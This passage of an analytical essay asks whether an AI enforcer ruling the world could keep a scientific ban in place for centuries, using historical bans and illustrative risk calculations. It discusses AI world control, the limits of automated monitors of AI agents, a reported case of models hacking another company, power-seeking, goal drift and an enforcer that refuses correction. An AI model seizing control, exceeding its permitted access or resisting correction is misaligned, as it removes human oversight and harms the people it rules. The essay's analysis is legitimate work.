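The argument that an AI enforcer would have no outside source therefore assumes that one system gains control of the world before any serious rival exists. Current development does not obviously lead there. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that several companies are working towards AI that can improve itself with little or no human help. If this produces several powerful systems, a scientist who faces a ban under one may find protection under another. The systems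 could agree to enforce the same ban, as most Italian rulers once cooperated with Rome, but a single defector would create an outside source.

A world ruler also could not abolish the facts that scientists study. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in peas in 1866, and few people noticed it. In 1900, several botanists reported the same patterns from their own experiments. An enforcer that burned every genetics book would still have to stop people from crossing peas and counting the results. Preventing experiments would be easier in a science that needs a particle accelerator.

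### How long a ban would last

The following invented numbers illustrate how much an enforcer would gain by removing each cause of failure. Suppose that in any year a ban has a 2.5% chance of ending because of a succession, a 1% chance because of rivals outside the ruler's reach, and a 0.5% chance because of leaks within it. These risks add up to about 4% a year. If the yearly risk r never changes, the ban lasts 1/r years on average, and its chance of lasting n years is (1 − r)^n.

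| Remaining causes of failure | Yearly risk | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succession, rivals and leaks | 4% | 25 years | 2% | Practically none |
| Rivals and leaks | 1.5% | 67 years | 22% | Less than one in a million |
| Leaks only | 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| Almost none | 0.01% | About 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

An immortal ruler of the whole world would face no successions or rivals. The ban would then last eight times as long on average, but it would still almost certainly fail within 1,000 years. For it to have a 90% chance of lasting that long, the ruler would also have to cut the risk from leaks about fiftyfold.

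The calculation treats the causes as separate, but they affect each other. If Caplan is right that contact with freer countries weakens a dictator's successors, getting rid of those countries would also reduce the risk from succession. Removing successions, however, could make revolt more likely. A new ruler can drop a predecessor's mistaken policy without admitting a mistake of his own, while a ruler who never leaves might let the damage grow until people revolt.

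### Whether the enforcer would need the banned science

Stalin kept his physicists at work because he wanted a bomb, and some of the people he exempted later sheltered geneticists. An AI enforcer that could do the science itself would not need human physicists, so it could dismiss them all.

AI already does part of the work in one science, the development of AI. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

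Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic calculated the share itself from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. The rise from February to August is so large that some of it is probably real, but the exact figure is less reliable.

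Much of this work still waits for human attention. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks, spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code had become the company's new bottleneck in 2026. According to a later company filing described in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, while engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing its work.

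A supervisor has to understand the work well enough to notice when it goes wrong. An enforcer that needed human supervisors would therefore have to keep training people in the science it wanted to ban, and those people could pass on what they knew. The enforcer could do without human supervisors only if AI did the whole job, including running power stations, making chips and repairing laboratory equipment. The 26% covers none of these tasks.

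A capable enforcer might also reduce other people's need for the banned science. Many people want medicine more than they want to know biology. Goertzel's Nanny would provide medicine to everybody, whereas the invented king's workshop met only his own need for clocks. But free medicine would not satisfy people who were curious about biology, and people who distrusted the enforcer would have a strong reason to learn how its medicines worked.

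### Officials who profit from leaks

Many Ming officials took a share of the profits from the smuggling they were supposed to stop. Copies of an AI program doing the officials' job would have no relatives to support and no use for a bribe, and the enforcer could inspect their records at any time.

No emperor could have checked a coastal patrol's decisions one by one before the patrol acted on them, but a company can already do this with AI agents. Raj reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 of Anthropic's agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before they carried it out. The monitor blocked more than 21,000 of over 1 billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed around 50 of the most serious to people.

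But these figures count the decisions the monitor blocked, so they cannot show how many bad ones it let through, which is the number that matters for a ban. The agents also work on the company's own computers, where the company can record everything they do. A monitor that watched people would have to interpret what it saw and heard in kitchens and garages, where much of the relevant activity leaves no record.

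AI officials might also disobey for reasons other than profit. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. An enforcer made up of thousands of agents would need much better control over them than AI companies have had over theirs. It might achieve this, since it would presumably be more capable than today's companies, but its agents would be more capable too.

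Another weakness of Bostrom's scheme is that human officers would review the suspicious recordings. They could take bribes, protect friends or use what they saw against enemies. To avoid this, the enforcer would have to do without them, and then no person would be in a position to notice if the monitoring went wrong.

### Where banned work meets permitted work

Human censors often judged work by what people called it. Catholic astronomers could keep using Copernicus's system if they called it a hypothesis, and Soviet geneticists worked in radiation biology laboratories. An AI that understood these sciences as well as the people it watched could instead check which flies a biologist crossed and what she recorded, so such disguises would probably stop working.

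Even a clever inspector would have trouble when forbidden work overlaps with permitted work. Suppose the enforcer forbids people to make viruses more infectious but still wants them to make vaccines. Both jobs require people who can grow viruses, read their genes and find out which changes matter. A vaccine researcher may need to know which mutations would help a virus escape her vaccine. Someone designing such a virus would need to know the same thing, and the two experiments can be identical up to the last step.

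Even very accurate monitoring then produces many false accusations. Suppose 10 million people work in sciences close to the banned one, and 100 of them secretly do banned work. A monitor that catches 99% of the guilty and wrongly accuses only one innocent person in 1,000 would flag 99 guilty people and about 10,000 innocent ones. The enforcer could investigate everyone it flagged, but it would not know that it had missed one guilty person. To catch that person too, it would have to loosen its standard of suspicion and accuse many more innocent people.

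The other solution is to widen the ban until its boundary is easy to police. Japanese inspectors did something like this when they rejected books for a passing mention of Christianity. An enforcer could forbid all laboratory work on viruses, and then all work on cells. An enforcer that wanted human scientists to cure diseases would lose a lot of useful research this way. One that did all the medical research itself, or didn't care about people's health, could widen the ban and lose little.

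### When one success is too many

Many rulers could tolerate violations of their bans because the violations did them little harm. The shogunate feared rebellion, so when it found farmers with unregistered guns, it mostly registered the guns. The Church could survive a few Protestant books in Venice. These bans could be useful to the ruler even when thousands of people broke them.

An AI enforcer might ban a science because it feared that a single success could produce Bostrom's home-made bomb or a rival AI able to overthrow the enforcer. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt the banned work and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding before the enforcer notices. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1% a year, ten times the total yearly risk that would give the ban a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

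The enforcer could get back to 0.01% by catching people ten times more reliably or by reducing the number who try from 1,000 to 100. Deterrence may be easier, since in Italy it seems to have done more damage to science than the loss of books. People who know that cameras cover every room and have never heard of anyone succeeding might stop trying. Children would grow up without teachers in the banned field, so after a few generations hardly anyone would know how to begin. But the people who still tried would be those least affected by fear, and would probably include some of the most careful.

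Goertzel considered the objection that the Nanny might not recognise a dangerous new technology in time. He compared its task to that of a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison is persuasive only for the first few years of the ban, because people, unlike chimpanzees, write down what they learn and pass it on to specialists, who would improve it for two centuries. To keep its lead without becoming more intelligent itself, the Nanny would have to restrict almost anything that made people or their tools more capable, a far broader ban than one on a few dangerous technologies.

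### Changes in the enforcer's own aims

Goertzel thinks people expect an AI ruler to become corrupt because human rulers do. He sees no reason why a system designed to pursue certain goals would replace them with selfish ones. His critics cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power even if their goals differed greatly. Goertzel answers that this applies to systems that compete with others of about equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors. He may be right about competition, but the Nanny would still have reason to seek power, because its instructions include stopping whatever threatens its work.

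An enforcer could also keep the exact wording of its goals but come to interpret them differently. If someone developed a new field that explained heredity without using the word "gene", the instruction "Prevent research in genetics" would not settle whether the ban covered it. Goertzel admits that the problem of specifying goals has no perfect solution, and he wants the Nanny to listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its instructions. But people who can correct an enforcer may also be able to talk it out of a ban. If the designers make it refuse all correction, any mistake in the original wording will last as long as the enforcer does.

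The enforcer would also have to decide whether to improve itself. If it replaced itself with better versions, each would in effect be a successor, and the problem Caplan described would return in another form. Raj reports Anthropic's warning that AI's growing role in building AI could make the systems harder for people to understand or control. An AI might check its successor more thoroughly than any person could, but it would still be checking something more capable than itself. If it upgraded once a year and each upgrade had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing its aims enough to end the ban, the ban would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, even if nothing else went wrong.

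The best reply from supporters of lock-in is probably that an enforcer without rivals might never need to upgrade. A system that rules the world, has stopped human science and can repair itself from exact copies has little reason to risk an upgrade. But it would have to be good enough from the start to handle every problem it would meet in the next 1,000 years.

### Why the old bans cannot settle it

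We can learn something about enforcement from historical bans, but very little about yearly risks as low as 0.01%. The Index was in legal force for 407 years, the Japanese limit on large ships for 218, the Ming sea ban for 196, the Japanese ban on Jesuit science books for 90 and the Soviet ban on genetics for 16. These five bans lasted 927 years in total, or about one ending for every 185 years. The figure covers only how long the bans were law and, like Kelly's chart, leaves out bans still in force.

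Even if all five bans had survived, a record of 927 years would be too short to show that the yearly risk of failure was as low as 0.01%. A ban with a yearly risk of 0.1% has about a 40% chance of lasting that long. Showing the lower risk with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years of bans without a failure.

More cases of the same kind would not help much either, because they would not show what happens when a ruler controls everywhere the banned work could continue. Supporters of the postponement view can point out that all five bans ended, and supporters of the single-ruler view can reply that none of the rulers had that much control. Both statements are true, but neither shows what would happen under a world ruler. The cases also involve only human rulers and officials, so they cannot show how often an AI enforcer would misread its instructions or lose control of its agents.

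Someone judging such an enforcer would therefore have to be unsure about its yearly risk of failure. If they thought 0.01% and 0.5% equally likely, they should give the ban about a 46% chance of lasting 1,000 years, compared with about 90% if they were sure the risk was 0.01%. Even if the ban then held for 200 years, there would still be about a 27% chance that the risk was 0.5%.
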